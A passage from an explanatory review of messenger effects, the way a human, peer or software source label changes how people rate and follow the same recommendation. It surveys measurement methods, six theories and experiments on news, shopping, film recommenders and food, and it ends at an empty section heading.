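# Messenger Effects: How a Human or Machine Source Changes the Way People Receive a Recommendation

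## What a messenger effect is and how it is measured

A messenger effect occurs when people believe, like or follow the same information to a different degree because of who or what they think is delivering it. The messenger can be a person, a group or software. Suppose a streaming site shows the same thriller to four groups of users, with the same poster, summary and place on the screen. One group sees the caption "Our critic's choice", another "Viewers loved this", another "Picked by our software", and the fourth sees no caption. If more people watch the thriller under the critic's caption than under the software's, the gap is a messenger effect, because only the stated messenger differed.

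Researchers call such captions source labels, meaning words or images that tell users who or what a recommendation comes from. A source label may be false. In the example, the site could have used one program to choose the thriller for everybody, whatever the caption said.

### Where the term comes from

The current use of "messenger" goes back to Dolan, Hallsworth and colleagues (2010), in *MINDSPACE*, an Institute for Government guide to behaviour for policymakers. The title is an acronym for nine influences on what people do, and the M stands for messenger. They summarise this influence as "we are heavily influenced by who communicates information", and point to the messenger's authority, the similarity between messenger and audience, and the audience's feelings about the messenger.

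They use the word broadly. As evidence they cite health programmes that changed behaviour more when research assistants or health educators ran them than when teachers or trained facilitators did. But a health educator may know more than a teacher, explain things better and answer questions differently. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the messenger's title from the effect of what the messenger does, a problem the film example was set up to avoid.

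Researchers who study digital interfaces adopted the term along with the idea of a nudge, which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised in 2008. A nudge changes how choices are laid out in a way that predictably shifts what people do, while keeping every option open and leaving incentives largely unchanged. The standard example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. A digital nudge does the same with parts of a user interface, such as a preselected box or a product rating.

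*Digital Nudging* (Mirsch, Lehrer and Jung, 2017) reviews 65 articles on nudging and finds the messenger effect in three of them, compared with 34 for framing (the way a choice is worded or presented). It describes only the most frequent effects in detail, so the messenger effect gets a line in a table and no example. *Application of Digital Nudging in Customer Journeys* (Schär and Stanoevska-Slabeva, 2019) reviews nudging across the search engines, social media and company websites that a buyer passes through. *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (Jesse and Jannach, 2020) cites that review as its source for the messenger effect in a catalogue of 87 nudging mechanisms.

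Jesse and Jannach write that every piece of information has a messenger, such as a human, a computer or a recommender system, and that users' picture of this messenger affects how they perceive the information. They classify the messenger effect under "social decision appeal", in a group of mechanisms that raise the messenger's reputation. The only other mechanism in the group is "expecting error", which means making a system forgiving of users' mistakes. Their entry on the messenger effect covers only perception, not whether people then click or buy.

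They also checked which of the 87 mechanisms researchers had tested in recommender systems. They found studies of 18, and the messenger effect was not among them. This is partly because they began by searching for papers that used some form of the word "nudge" alongside "recommender", and they concede that they may have missed work under other names. Psychologists and computer scientists had by then been running experiments on human and machine advice for decades, mostly without calling anything a nudge. Still, Jesse and Jannach are conjecturing when they suggest that messenger effects might raise users' trust in a recommender and, with it, how often they accept its suggestions.

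Under Thaler and Sunstein's original definition, a nudge also has to benefit the person nudged. A critic's caption that a site adds to sell more films would not be a nudge by that definition, but it could still produce a messenger effect, which researchers would measure in the same way.

### What the software does behind the caption

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items for a user. Most such systems draw on one or more of three methods.

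Collaborative filtering finds people whose past ratings or purchases resemble yours and ranks the items they liked that you have not seen. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a field experiment with online retailers in which shoppers saw two forms of it, one based on what other people had viewed and the other on what they had bought. Content-based filtering uses the features of the items. If you have watched several slow Scandinavian thrillers, it looks for films with a matching genre, language, director or cast. Demographic filtering uses facts about the user, such as age or place of residence, to suggest what is popular among similar people.

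The recommendation method determines which captions are honest. For a film chosen by collaborative filtering, "Viewers like you enjoyed this" and "Picked by our software" are both true. Amazon's heading "Customers Who Bought This Item Also Bought" mentions the customers, though a program selected the items, and Mirsch and colleagues use it as an example of a nudge through social norms. A human source and a machine source are therefore often two descriptions of one process, and a designer has to choose which one users see.

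Showing a recommendation also has effects that don't depend on its caption. A list puts some films at the top and leaves most of the catalogue out, and people choose more often from what they see. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022), a field experiment on the film site MovieLens, uses a model in which a recommendation both makes the user consider a film and gives information about how much that user will like it. If a site adds a row of "critic's choices" and viewing rises, that doesn't yet show a messenger effect, because the extra row alone might have caused the increase.

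### The basic experiment

To isolate the messenger's effect, researchers keep the recommendation the same and randomly assign the source label each participant sees. Random assignment matters because people who seek out film critics differ from people who let software choose. They may be older or fussier, or watch more films. Randomizing spreads such differences roughly evenly across the groups, so any difference in results beyond chance comes from the label.

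People who see no source label may assume a source themselves, and on a streaming site many will assume an algorithm, so an unlabeled group may not be a neutral baseline. Researchers also have to decide whether each participant sees one label or several. Someone who rates a film recommended by a "critic" and then one recommended by "software" can guess what the study is about and may answer accordingly. Using separate groups avoids this but requires more people.

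A label can only affect people who notice it, so careful experimenters ask participants afterwards what source they were shown. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on how people judge fallacies in written comments, between 82% and 88% of participants in four of the conditions correctly identified the source. The measured effect shrinks when participants overlook the label. If the label changes the ratings of everyone who notices it by 0.40 points and 15% overlook it, the average rating changes by only 0.34 points.

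### Label, style and quality

A film critic writes differently from a piece of software and may also have better taste. Studies that compare human and machine sources often don't separate the source label, the style of the message and the quality of what is recommended, so a preference for "the human" can come from any of them.

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, varied label and style separately. They wrote advice for eight money decisions in three styles, one neutral and analytical like an AI assistant's, one structured around principles like a certified planner's, and one informal and anecdotal like an online forum post. The facts, figures, core reasoning and recommended course stayed the same. The 285 American adults in the study saw advice with the right label, no label or a wrong one, such as AI-style text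 under a planner's name. If readers prefer the planner-style version even when it has no label, the label cannot be the cause. The researchers acknowledge that each style combines tone, structure and framing, so the experiment cannot show which of these caused an effect.

An experiment needs to vary the actual author and the named author separately to distinguish a messenger effect from a difference in text quality. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) did this with health texts. Participants trusted the AI-written texts more, but they also trusted texts more when these were labelled as human-written. An experiment that compared only human texts labelled "human" with AI texts labelled "AI" would have measured the combined result of these opposing effects, without showing either one.

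Identical text also has a drawback. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, a longer account of the same financial experiment, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) point out that it removes the cues people normally use to recognise a source. A doctor's advice, for example, would not normally read exactly like a chatbot's. The basic label experiment is a good way to measure the effect of the name alone, but a small effect leaves open how much name, manner and competence together matter outside the laboratory.

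### Compared with which human?

The result also depends on the human benchmark, which is the kind of person or group the machine is compared with. Suppose users rate their interest in the thriller on a seven-point scale, and the average is 5.4 under the critic's caption, 5.0 under the software's and 4.7 under "Viewers loved this". For the same film and software, a researcher who compared the software with the critic could correctly report algorithm aversion, a preference for a human source over a machine source that is as good or better. Another who compared it with the viewers could correctly report algorithm appreciation, a preference for the machine when the information is the same.

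In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) think it unsurprising that studies disagree, given how much they differ in who relies on which advice and for what purpose. Results also depend on how the machine is described. In *Who is the Expert?*, changing how much expertise the human and the algorithm appeared to have produced algorithm appreciation in one experiment and aversion in another. A finding that people "prefer humans" is therefore incomplete without a description of both the humans and the machine.

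### What to measure

Participants can rate a recommendation, say whether they trust it or would follow it, or actually follow it. These outcomes may not change together. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia and colleagues use "overall quality" to mean a participant's general evaluation of the advice, "trust" to mean whether they would trust it in the position of the person in the story, and "intended reliance" to mean whether they would feel comfortable following it. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the use of advice in a decision, so people can trust a source and ignore it, or follow one they do not much trust because nothing better is available.

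Intended reliance is still measured by questionnaire, whereas uptake is measured by what people do, such as clicking, watching, buying, or revising an estimate. In *Vis Ex Machina* (Zehrung and Battle, 2021), participants at first preferred human recommenders of charts, but their actions suggested that they did not care about the source. A study that collected only ratings would have missed this apparent indifference.

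Researchers usually measure differences in ratings with the effect size d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation in the thriller example is 1.2 points, the software's d is (5.0 − 5.4) / 1.2 = −0.33 against the critic and (5.0 − 4.7) / 1.2 = 0.25 against other viewers. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare results from a seven-point scale with results from a hundred-point one, but the same gap in points then gives a larger d in a group of people who mostly agree.

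Papers differ in which average they subtract from the other, so the same preference can give a positive or a negative d. In this report, a negative d always means that people preferred the human source. The sign also depends on whether a high score is good or bad. Kapadia and colleagues compared expert-style with AI-style advice and report d = 0.27 for overall quality and d = −0.27 for risk of financial harm. Both results favour the expert style, because lower risk is better, so this report gives both as −0.27.

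For clicks and purchases, researchers compare percentages, and there are two ways to do so. If 4% of users watch the thriller under the software's caption and 5% under the critic's, the rise is one percentage point, or 25% in relative terms. Had the figures been 40% and 41%, it would still be one percentage point but a relative rise of only 2.5%. A relative figure without its starting rate tells a reader very little. In the Institute for Government guide, Dolan and colleagues cite a 1,000% increase in smoking among teenagers with two peers who smoke, and give no starting rate. An increase of that size could take smoking from 1% to 11% or from 5% to 55%. (It also concerns what peers do, and so says nothing about messengers in the narrow sense.)

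Advice about numbers allows a finer measure. A participant makes an estimate, receives someone else's, and may then revise. Weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a film sold 100 thousand tickets in its first weekend. An adviser says 140 thousand, and the person settles on 120 thousand. The weight of advice is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 20 / 40 = 0.5. It is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully. To find a messenger effect, researchers give everyone the same advice, attribute it to either a statistician or an algorithm, and compare the average weights. How the adviser is described affects the weight. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*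 and found that people moved on average 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser was described as poor and 48% when the adviser was described as good.

The formula cannot produce a weight when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* reports that this happened in 0.67% of cases in one study, and treats those cases as missing. Weights exceed 1 when people overshoot the advice and fall below 0 when they move away from it, and researchers commonly cut these back to 1 or 0. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* used a version with absolute values, which drops the minus signs. Under that version, a participant who starts at 100, hears 140 and retreats to 90 scores 0.25, as if he or she had accepted a quarter of the advice. With the signs kept, the score is −0.25, which the usual practice cuts to 0.

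A high weight on advice does not necessarily mean a more accurate estimate. If the film sold 90 thousand tickets, the participant who moved from 100 to 120 thousand ended up less accurate. The measure also requires a numerical estimate, so it suits forecasts and prices better than choices such as which film to watch, where researchers must rely on ratings and clicks.

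## Theories of why the source matters

An experiment with source labels can show that people prefer a thriller recommended by a critic to one recommended by a program without showing why. Researchers in psychology, communication and marketing have proposed six main explanations. These overlap, and several may hold for the same user at once, but they predict messenger effects under different conditions. Each makes at least one prediction that could be proved wrong.

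### Source credibility

The oldest explanation is that people accept a message more readily when they think its source knows the subject and is honest about it. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students four short articles on topical questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine, each with a source named at the end. Some students read the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others read the same text attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. Five days earlier, in what the students took for an unrelated opinion survey, 93.7% had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1.3% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

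The researchers counted how often opinions moved towards an article's position and subtracted the cases where they moved away. The net figure was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The gap was widest for the article on submarines (36.0% against zero), while a movie-gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine on the future of cinemas. The source's name affected how far students accepted the material but had no measurable effect on how much they learned, as they got 3.4 and 3.3 of four quiz questions right with the two kinds of source.

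Four weeks later the gap had closed. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, a delayed rise that researchers call the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggest that readers first reject *Pravda*'s argument because of the name, then gradually stop connecting the two. Their main analysis includes only 61 students and has no group that read the articles without a source, so it cannot show whether Oppenheimer's name made the argument more persuasive or *Pravda*'s made it less so. Hovland and Weiss lean towards the second explanation.

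Later work supports the general effect. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues, which found an advantage for credible sources of d = 0.35 or 0.42, depending on the method of averaging, when researchers measured attitudes immediately after the message. The advantage varied with how much people already knew, how strongly they already felt and how long researchers waited to measure their attitudes.

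Credibility has two parts, expertise and trustworthiness, and a source can have one without the other. An online shop's software may be expert on films but untrustworthy because it favours the ones with the highest profit margin. Yoo and Gretzel (2008), in *The influence of perceived credibility on preferences for recommender systems*, built a questionnaire for travel recommenders and found the same two dimensions that earlier researchers had found for human speakers. Perceived accuracy clearly matters. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on systems that they had heard, or seen, to be more accurate. The credibility theory would be in doubt if people rated a human and a machine as equally expert and trustworthy but still followed one of them more.

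### Mental shortcuts

Sundar (2008) argues in *The MAIN Model* that people online often put very little thought into judging credibility, because they face too much material from too many layers of sources to assess each one. MAIN stands for modality, agency, interactivity and navigability, four features of digital media. Agency, meaning who or what appears to be the source, is the feature that concerns labels. In the model, a feature of the interface supplies a cue that triggers a heuristic (a rule of thumb already stored in memory), which the person uses to judge quality quickly.

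Under the machine heuristic, people assume that a machine's choice is objective and free of ideological bias. Under the bandwagon heuristic, they assume that what many others like must be good. Under the authority heuristic, they believe an official body or a recognised expert. Sundar cites an experiment that he and the communication researcher Clifford Nass ran with identical online news stories. Readers rated the stories higher in quality when they thought a computer had chosen them than when they thought news editors had, and they liked the stories best when they thought other users had chosen them. A site that uses collaborative filtering can therefore trigger the machine or the bandwagon heuristic, depending on whether it credits its recommendations to a computer or to other users, both of which are true.

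Sundar also describes an effect that competes with the machine heuristic, in which human features such as a voice or a personality make people feel they are dealing with a social being. He expects this feeling to help with emotional and social content, and the machine heuristic to help where objectivity matters.

Shortcuts should matter less to people who have reason to think hard. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, describe a classic study in which the source swayed people when the issue hardly affected them, and the strength of the arguments swayed them when it did. A label should also work best on people who already believe the rule it triggers, but the evidence for this is less clear. Oh and Park (2022), in *Are You Aware of What You Are Watching?*, showed 89 South Korean adults the same list of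 14 videos, half of them inappropriate, and said that either an algorithm or a human editor had chosen them. Attitudes averaged 4.18 out of 7 for the algorithm and 3.62 for the editor, a difference of about d = 0.43 in the algorithm's favour. But among people with high trust in machines, those who were more convinced that a machine had chosen the videos liked them less. Oh and Park think these people had expected the algorithm to know their tastes, but the list was not tailored to them. This reversal may not be reliable, because answers to the trust questions were not very consistent with one another and participants gave them after seeing the videos.

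Sundar acknowledges that one cue can trigger both favourable and unfavourable heuristics, which makes the model hard to refute as a whole. For example, the machine heuristic would explain a rise in ratings under the label "Picked by our software", and the lack of a human presence would explain a fall. A fair test would have to measure people's heuristics before showing them any label.

### Computers as social actors

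In the 1990s Nass and his colleagues made the more radical claim that people apply to computers the social rules they use with one another, without meaning to and without believing that the computer is a person. Byron Reeves and Nass argued that the mind has no separate way of reacting to a machine that gives praise, because it evolved when only living creatures behaved socially. They allowed no exceptions for age or experience, writing that "all people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media".

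Their best-known test concerned politeness. People tend to judge someone more kindly when that person asks for the feedback than when a third party does. In the 1994 study, a computer taught students a set of facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Ten students evaluated it on the same computer and ten on an identical machine in another room. The first group rated it 5.6 out of 10, as if being polite to it, and the second rated it 4.5.

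Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 participants and found 5.7 in both groups. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".) Heyselaar suggests that people react socially to a technology only while it is new, but also that they may have been polite in both rooms because they now assume that computers share data. Either way, the most direct test of the claim that experience makes no difference did not support it. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* still predicts that the theory will hold for chatbots, which are newer and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. *One size fits all?* reports that people treated robots less considerately than humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to robots.

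In its strong form, the theory implies that labeling a source as software should make little difference if the software behaves like a person. A weaker version allows the label to matter. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* argues that telling people about the AI leaves its social cues in place but may change how they interpret them. People who seem to respond to a computer may instead have someone behind it in mind. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, asked whether people respond to the machine itself or to an unseen programmer. If they respond to the programmer, "Picked by our software" means something close to "Picked by the people who run this site".

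### Uniqueness neglect

People can think a machine is accurate in general and still expect it to be wrong about them. In *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) use the term "uniqueness neglect" for patients' fear that an AI provider is less able than a human one to account for their individual characteristics and circumstances. In their studies, people who saw themselves as more unusual resisted medical AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

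Pezzo and Beckstead asked in a commentary whether people were rejecting AI on this ground alone, whatever its other merits. Longoni and colleagues (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that they had found resistance when all else was equal, and that people weigh it against other attributes. A large enough advantage in accuracy could therefore outweigh this resistance. Researchers have since combined the idea behind it with beliefs about competence in the Capability-Personalization Framework, which is discussed with the pooled analyses.

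Extending uniqueness neglect from medicine to films is a guess, but a natural one, since people like to think of their taste as their own. If it explains why users resist "Picked by our software", the resistance should fade when the label is "Chosen from your viewing history", and it should be weaker when users are picking a film for a friend. If neither happens, something else is the cause. The belief that software overlooks what is unique about each user may also be backwards, since a critic's choice is the same for every visitor to the site, while a collaborative filter ranks films separately for each of them.

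### Persuasion knowledge

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, complained that theories of persuasion had ignored what people know about persuaders. Consumers learn over the years what marketers want and which tactics they use. They draw on this knowledge to cope with a sales attempt and to revise their opinion of the product and the seller. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe this knowledge as literacy in common marketing tactics combined with assumptions about marketers' goals.

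People who notice an attempt to persuade them often resist it, though a shopper can recognise a discount as a tactic and take it anyway. This mechanism differs from credibility because it depends on noticing the attempt. If a friend whose taste you trust recommends a film and then mentions that she gets a commission on the tickets, you still trust her taste, but you now hear the recommendation as a pitch.

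An experiment to test this theory would recommend the same film to two groups with the same caption, and tell one group that the site earns a fee for each viewing. If the theory is right, fewer people in that group should watch the film, and the drop should occur only among those who notice the disclosure and understand what it implies. The theory makes no fixed prediction about machines, because some users may think that software has nothing to sell, while others think of the company behind it.

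### The label as evidence

The last explanation needs neither shortcuts nor suspicion. Someone who has not seen a film cannot check whether a recommendation is right, and the identity of the recommender is evidence about that. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment:

P(suits me | recommended) = P(recommended | suits me) × P(suits me) / P(recommended)

If 50 of 100 films would suit a particular user, the probability that any one of them suits the user starts at 0.50. A critic who recommends 70% of the suitable films and 30% of the others makes 35 good suggestions and 15 bad ones, so the critic's recommendation should raise the user's estimate to 35/50, or 0.70. A system that film companies pay to promote their films might recommend 80% of the suitable films and 60% of the others, making 40 good suggestions and 30 bad ones. Its recommendation should raise the estimate only to 40/70, or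 about 0.57.

The paid system recommends more of the good films than the critic does (80% against 70%), but its recommendation is weaker evidence because it also recommends more of the bad ones (60% against 30%). The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 70/30 = 2.33 for the critic and 80/60 = 1.33 for the system. A source that recommends everything has a ratio of 1 and leaves belief at 0.50. The lack of a recommendation is also evidence. If the critic doesn't recommend a film, belief in it falls to 0.30. If the system doesn't, belief falls to 0.33, because the system recommends most films and an omission is therefore informative.

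The paid system could even be a better judge of films than the critic. Suppose that half the time it recommends a film simply because someone paid, and the other half it judges on merit, recommending 60% of the suitable films and 20% of the others. Overall, it would then recommend 80% of the suitable films and 60% of the others, matching its figures. On merit alone, its recommendation would raise belief to 0.75, above the critic's 0.70, but the paid recommendations lower this to 0.57. Expertise and trustworthiness therefore affect belief separately. *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies* defines them similarly, as a source's likely capability and likely intention to give accurate information.

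Young and de-Wit (2025), in *The Bias-and-Expertise Model*, build a formal model along these lines for politics. In the model, a wholly biased source says whatever suits its side, so its claims carry no information about the facts. A claim that goes against a source's bias is especially persuasive. By the same reasoning, users should pay attention when a studio's site recommends a rival's film.

Labels can also be evidence about who else got the message. If a site shows "Top pick" to every visitor, the choice cannot depend on any one visitor's taste, so a user with unusual tastes should discount it. Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when they judge independently. Two independent critics, each with the rates above, raise belief to about 0.84, but if the second copied the first, it stays at 0.70.

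A recommendation can change what people believe about its source as well as about the item recommended. Collins and colleagues work with a model in which a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one says yes or no at random, with equal probability. Suppose a user thinks a film has a 10% chance of suiting them and a new recommender has a 50% chance of being reliable, and the recommender picks that film. The chance that the recommender is reliable and the film is suitable was 5%, and the chance that the recommender is unreliable and happened to say yes was 25%. Belief that the recommender is reliable should therefore drop from 50% to 5/30, about 17%, while belief that the film is suitable rises from 10% to 25%. In this model, an unexpected suggestion lowers trust in the recommender even before the user watches the film. In their experiments, with claims such as that valium is one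 of the best remedies for a severe cough, people revised their view of a source according to how expected its claim was.

### Are messenger effects biases?

A messenger effect is not necessarily a bias, even though the text is identical, because the source can be good evidence. A patient who accepts a doctor's advice without reading the medical literature is using such evidence. Logic textbooks have long encouraged people to see these effects as biases by listing appeals to authority and attacks on the speaker among the fallacies. Collins and colleagues side with more recent work that treats such arguments as often reasonable.

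The disagreement is about whether the same text is the same evidence whoever it comes from. This is nearly true of a proof that the reader can check line by line, but not of "You will enjoy this thriller", because the reader has little to go on apart from who said it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), whose title refers to the unknown process that generates a piece of advice, raises this as a problem for label experiments. Human and AI judgements often differ, and people have beliefs about how they differ, so a researcher who puts a human name on a machine's advice has created an untypical human adviser. The same paper plots data from Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which people updated similarly on identical advice whether it was labelled as human or AI. The inference account can explain that result, provided that those people thought the two sources were about equally accurate.

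This account is weak because some set of beliefs will justify almost any messenger effect, so it can be tested only if researchers measure the beliefs separately. Young and de-Wit recorded, or reasonably assumed, each participant's starting beliefs, calculated what that person ought to conclude, and found that the model predicted the answers. However, their participants were judging what a fictional character should believe, which may prompt more careful reasoning than people use when forming their own beliefs. A tougher test is to show users a source's full record on films similar to the one it recommends. If the source's name still affects users once they know its hit rate, something other than inference about accuracy is at work.

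Some of these effects do look like mistakes by the reader. In the Yale experiment, the students' view of *Pravda*'s trustworthiness had not changed significantly after four weeks, yet their resistance to its article had worn off. Forgetting explains that better than reasoning does. Hovland and Weiss also asked whether each author's conclusion followed from the facts presented. Among students who already agreed with the article, 71.7% said yes when the source was trusted and 51.2% when it was distrusted. They had the text in front of them, so the source should have mattered less, although a reader may fairly suspect *Pravda* of leaving facts out.

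A person can also reason correctly from a false belief. Someone who thinks the critic is right far more often than the software, when the opposite is true, will follow the critic and choose worse films. Calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches a source's actual reliability, requires both sound reasoning and correct beliefs about the source.

### What each theory predicts

The entries below follow from the theories' mechanisms, but the originators did not state several of them. The last column covers a reminder such as "Picked by our software" on a site where everyone already assumes that software makes the picks.

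| Theory | Factual task | Matter of taste | Source has just erred | Users already know it is a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source credibility | People follow whichever source seems more expert and honest | The same, with expertise now meaning knowledge of taste | Uptake falls as perceived expertise falls | No effect unless the reminder changes perceived expertise or honesty |
| Mental shortcuts | The machine label helps | "Other viewers" or a human touch helps more | People who expected most of machines are the most disappointed | Small effect, by bringing the heuristic to mind |
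| Computers as social actors | Human-like software gets the same response as a person | The same | People soften their criticism when the machine itself asks | No effect |
| Uniqueness neglect | Little resistance to the machine | Resistance, strongest in people who feel unusual | A poor fit confirms the worry | Resistance continues until the system shows that it tailors its choices |
| Persuasion knowledge | Resistance if the source stands to gain | The same | More resistance if the error favoured the seller | Depends on whether users see a seller behind the machine |
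| Rational inference | People follow the source with the better record | People follow the source whose choices best track their own taste | Trust falls by as much as the error reveals | No effect, because the label brings no news |

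## Experiments that change the stated source of a recommendation

The theories in the table predict different effects from a new caption, and the most direct way to test them is to change the captions while keeping the recommendations the same.

These experiments usually deceive participants, because some of the captions are false. Researchers normally tell participants the truth at the end. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* mentions an alternative without deception, which is to select human advisers whose recommendations already match the machine's. But people who always agree with a machine are not typical advisers, and most researchers in this field have preferred to deceive participants briefly.

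### News and shopping in the early 2000s

Sundar's claims about the machine and bandwagon heuristics rest partly on an experiment in Sundar and Nass's *Conceptualizing sources in online news* (2001). Each of 48 people read the same six news stories through an online service and filled in a paper questionnaire after each one. The researchers told some participants that news editors had selected the stories, others that the computer terminal had, and others that the service's other users had. The remaining participants picked from a list of headlines and thought they had selected the stories themselves, but every headline led to the same article, as the Gnovis Blog's *Are Online News Editors Devalued Despots?* explains.

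Sundar reports that readers gave the best ratings overall to news stories supposedly picked by other users, and rated the computer's supposed picks higher in quality than the editors'. They rated the stories they had supposedly picked themselves about the same as the editors' picks for liking, quality, credibility and how representative of the news they seemed. It is a little surprising that the feeling of choosing did not raise the ratings above those for the editors' picks.

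The 48 people were split among four labels, so about 12 readers saw each one. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is around 1.2 standard deviations or more, well above the usual threshold for a large effect. Small studies that do detect an effect also tend to overestimate its size. The direction of these results is therefore more reliable than their size, but even the direction may not apply today, because no news site would now credit its front page to a "computer terminal".

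Senecal and Nantel (2004) asked a similar question about online shopping, with 487 people. A recommendation labelled "recommender system" influenced their product choices more than one labelled "human experts" or "other consumers". The experiment measured what people chose, which is more useful to a shop than ratings. But its results conflict with the news experiment, where other users did better than the machine. Products differ from news, and "recommender system" probably sounded more impressive in 2004, when many shoppers had little experience of one, than it does to people who have spent years ignoring such recommendations.

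### Captions that describe the method

A site that credits software for its recommendations can describe that software in different ways, and the description affects how users respond. Liao, Sundar and Walther (2022), in *User Trust in Recommendation Systems*, built a prototype film recommender and told each of 226 people that it used collaborative, content-based or demographic filtering. They also varied whether the films were good or bad, which made six versions with about 38 people in each.

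According to *Subtle signals can influence whether people trust online recommendations* (2022), Penn State's account of the study, participants first filled in a form about themselves or their film tastes, which made the personalisation believable. They then received recommendations with a label and a description of how the system had chosen the films. No filtering took place. The films differed between the good and bad versions but were the same for all three supposed methods.

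People trusted the system labeled "collaborative" most, followed by "content-based" and then "demographic". The collaborative label kept its lead with both good and bad films, though bad films may still have reduced trust. The researchers think people saw suggestions based on their past viewing as a reflection of who they are, and suggestions based on age and gender as less so. This is a concern for designers because all three labels described the same films, so any difference in trust between them meant that at least some users trusted the system too much or too little.

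Participants also tended to credit themselves when the films were good, because they had supplied the information, and to blame the system when the films were bad. This self-serving bias was weaker under the demographic label. Liao and her colleagues expected the bias, but it complicates the computers-as-social-actors theory, because taking credit for a friend's good suggestion would break an ordinary social rule.

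In a 2024 study, Liu and Wang changed only the wording of the explanation given with a recommendation. They showed 268 people recommendations for wine and vacuum cleaners, with explanations that referred to humans, the machine, a proxy (something acting on another's behalf) or no source at all. The wording affected how much human or machine agency people saw in the recommendation, meaning who they thought was really making it, whether or not they understood how the technology works. People who saw more human agency were more confident in choosing from the suggestions, apparently because they thought the system was more competent. They were also more willing to give it personal information, apparently because they thought it was more honest.

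The last step of that argument is weaker than the others because Liu and Wang randomised the wording but could not randomise how much human agency each person perceived. Someone inclined to see people behind software may also be inclined to trust things in general, which would produce the same pattern whatever the caption said. Other researchers had already run a field experiment on the Chinese app WeChat with a related pair of captions, one mentioning similar users and the other similar items.

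### Practical and sensory products

Liu and Wang used wine and vacuum cleaners to compare a product people buy for pleasure with one they buy for its usefulness. Longoni and Cian (2022) focused on that contrast in *Artificial Intelligence in Utilitarian vs. Hedonic Contexts*. They distinguish utilitarian qualities, which are practical (how warm a coat is), from hedonic ones, which are about pleasure and the senses (how the fabric feels). They claim, based on data from more than 3,000 participants, that people prefer AI recommenders when practical qualities matter and human ones when sensory qualities do. They call this the word-of-machine effect.

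In an experiment on real estate, the researchers asked some participants to think about a property in practical terms and others to think about how enjoyable it would be to live there. According to Darden, the University of Virginia business school where Cian teaches, 60% of the first group chose the property that a realtor's "proprietary algorithm" had picked, while 76% of the second group chose the human realtor's suggestion. If an even split means indifference, the human's advantage in the second group (26 points) was much larger than the algorithm's advantage in the first (10 points).

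Longoni and Cian also tested whether the label survives contact with the product. In their 2020 summary, *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations—or Resist Them*, they describe giving people one of two chocolate cakes, supposedly made from ingredients that an AI chocolatier or a human one had selected. The cakes were identical. People who ate the "AI" cake found it less tasty and healthier. This is an awkward result for anyone who hopes that users will simply judge a recommendation by trying it, since these people had the cake in their mouths and the caption still affected the verdict. (Whether it would affect the tenth slice is another matter.)

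The researchers attribute the effect to a common belief that AI is more competent at practical matters and humans at sensory ones. They stress that the belief need not be true, and point out that food companies already use AI to create new flavours. Two further results support their account. The effect weakened when they prompted people to question their assumptions about what algorithms can and cannot do, as expected if those assumptions were driving it. When people wanted something matched to their unique preferences, the effect reversed for practical goals and they preferred a human, as the theory of uniqueness neglect predicts.

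Other evidence is weaker because it is correlational. In one study, people imagined buying a winter coat and rated how much its practical attributes, such as breathability, and its sensory attributes mattered to them. Those who cared more about the practical attributes leaned more towards AI. But the researchers did not assign people to care about those attributes, and people who do may also like technology, which could explain the result.

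All this work predates the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The participants' idea of an AI recommender probably came from shopping sites and science fiction, whereas many people have since asked a chatbot for a recipe or a holiday plan. Consumers around 2020 believed that machines know about vacuum cleaners but not about chocolate, and how much of that belief remains needs to be measured again. The more durable finding is that a label's effect depends on what people believe its source is good at, so the same label can help one product and hurt another.

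### An ordinary expert and a "Super Expert"

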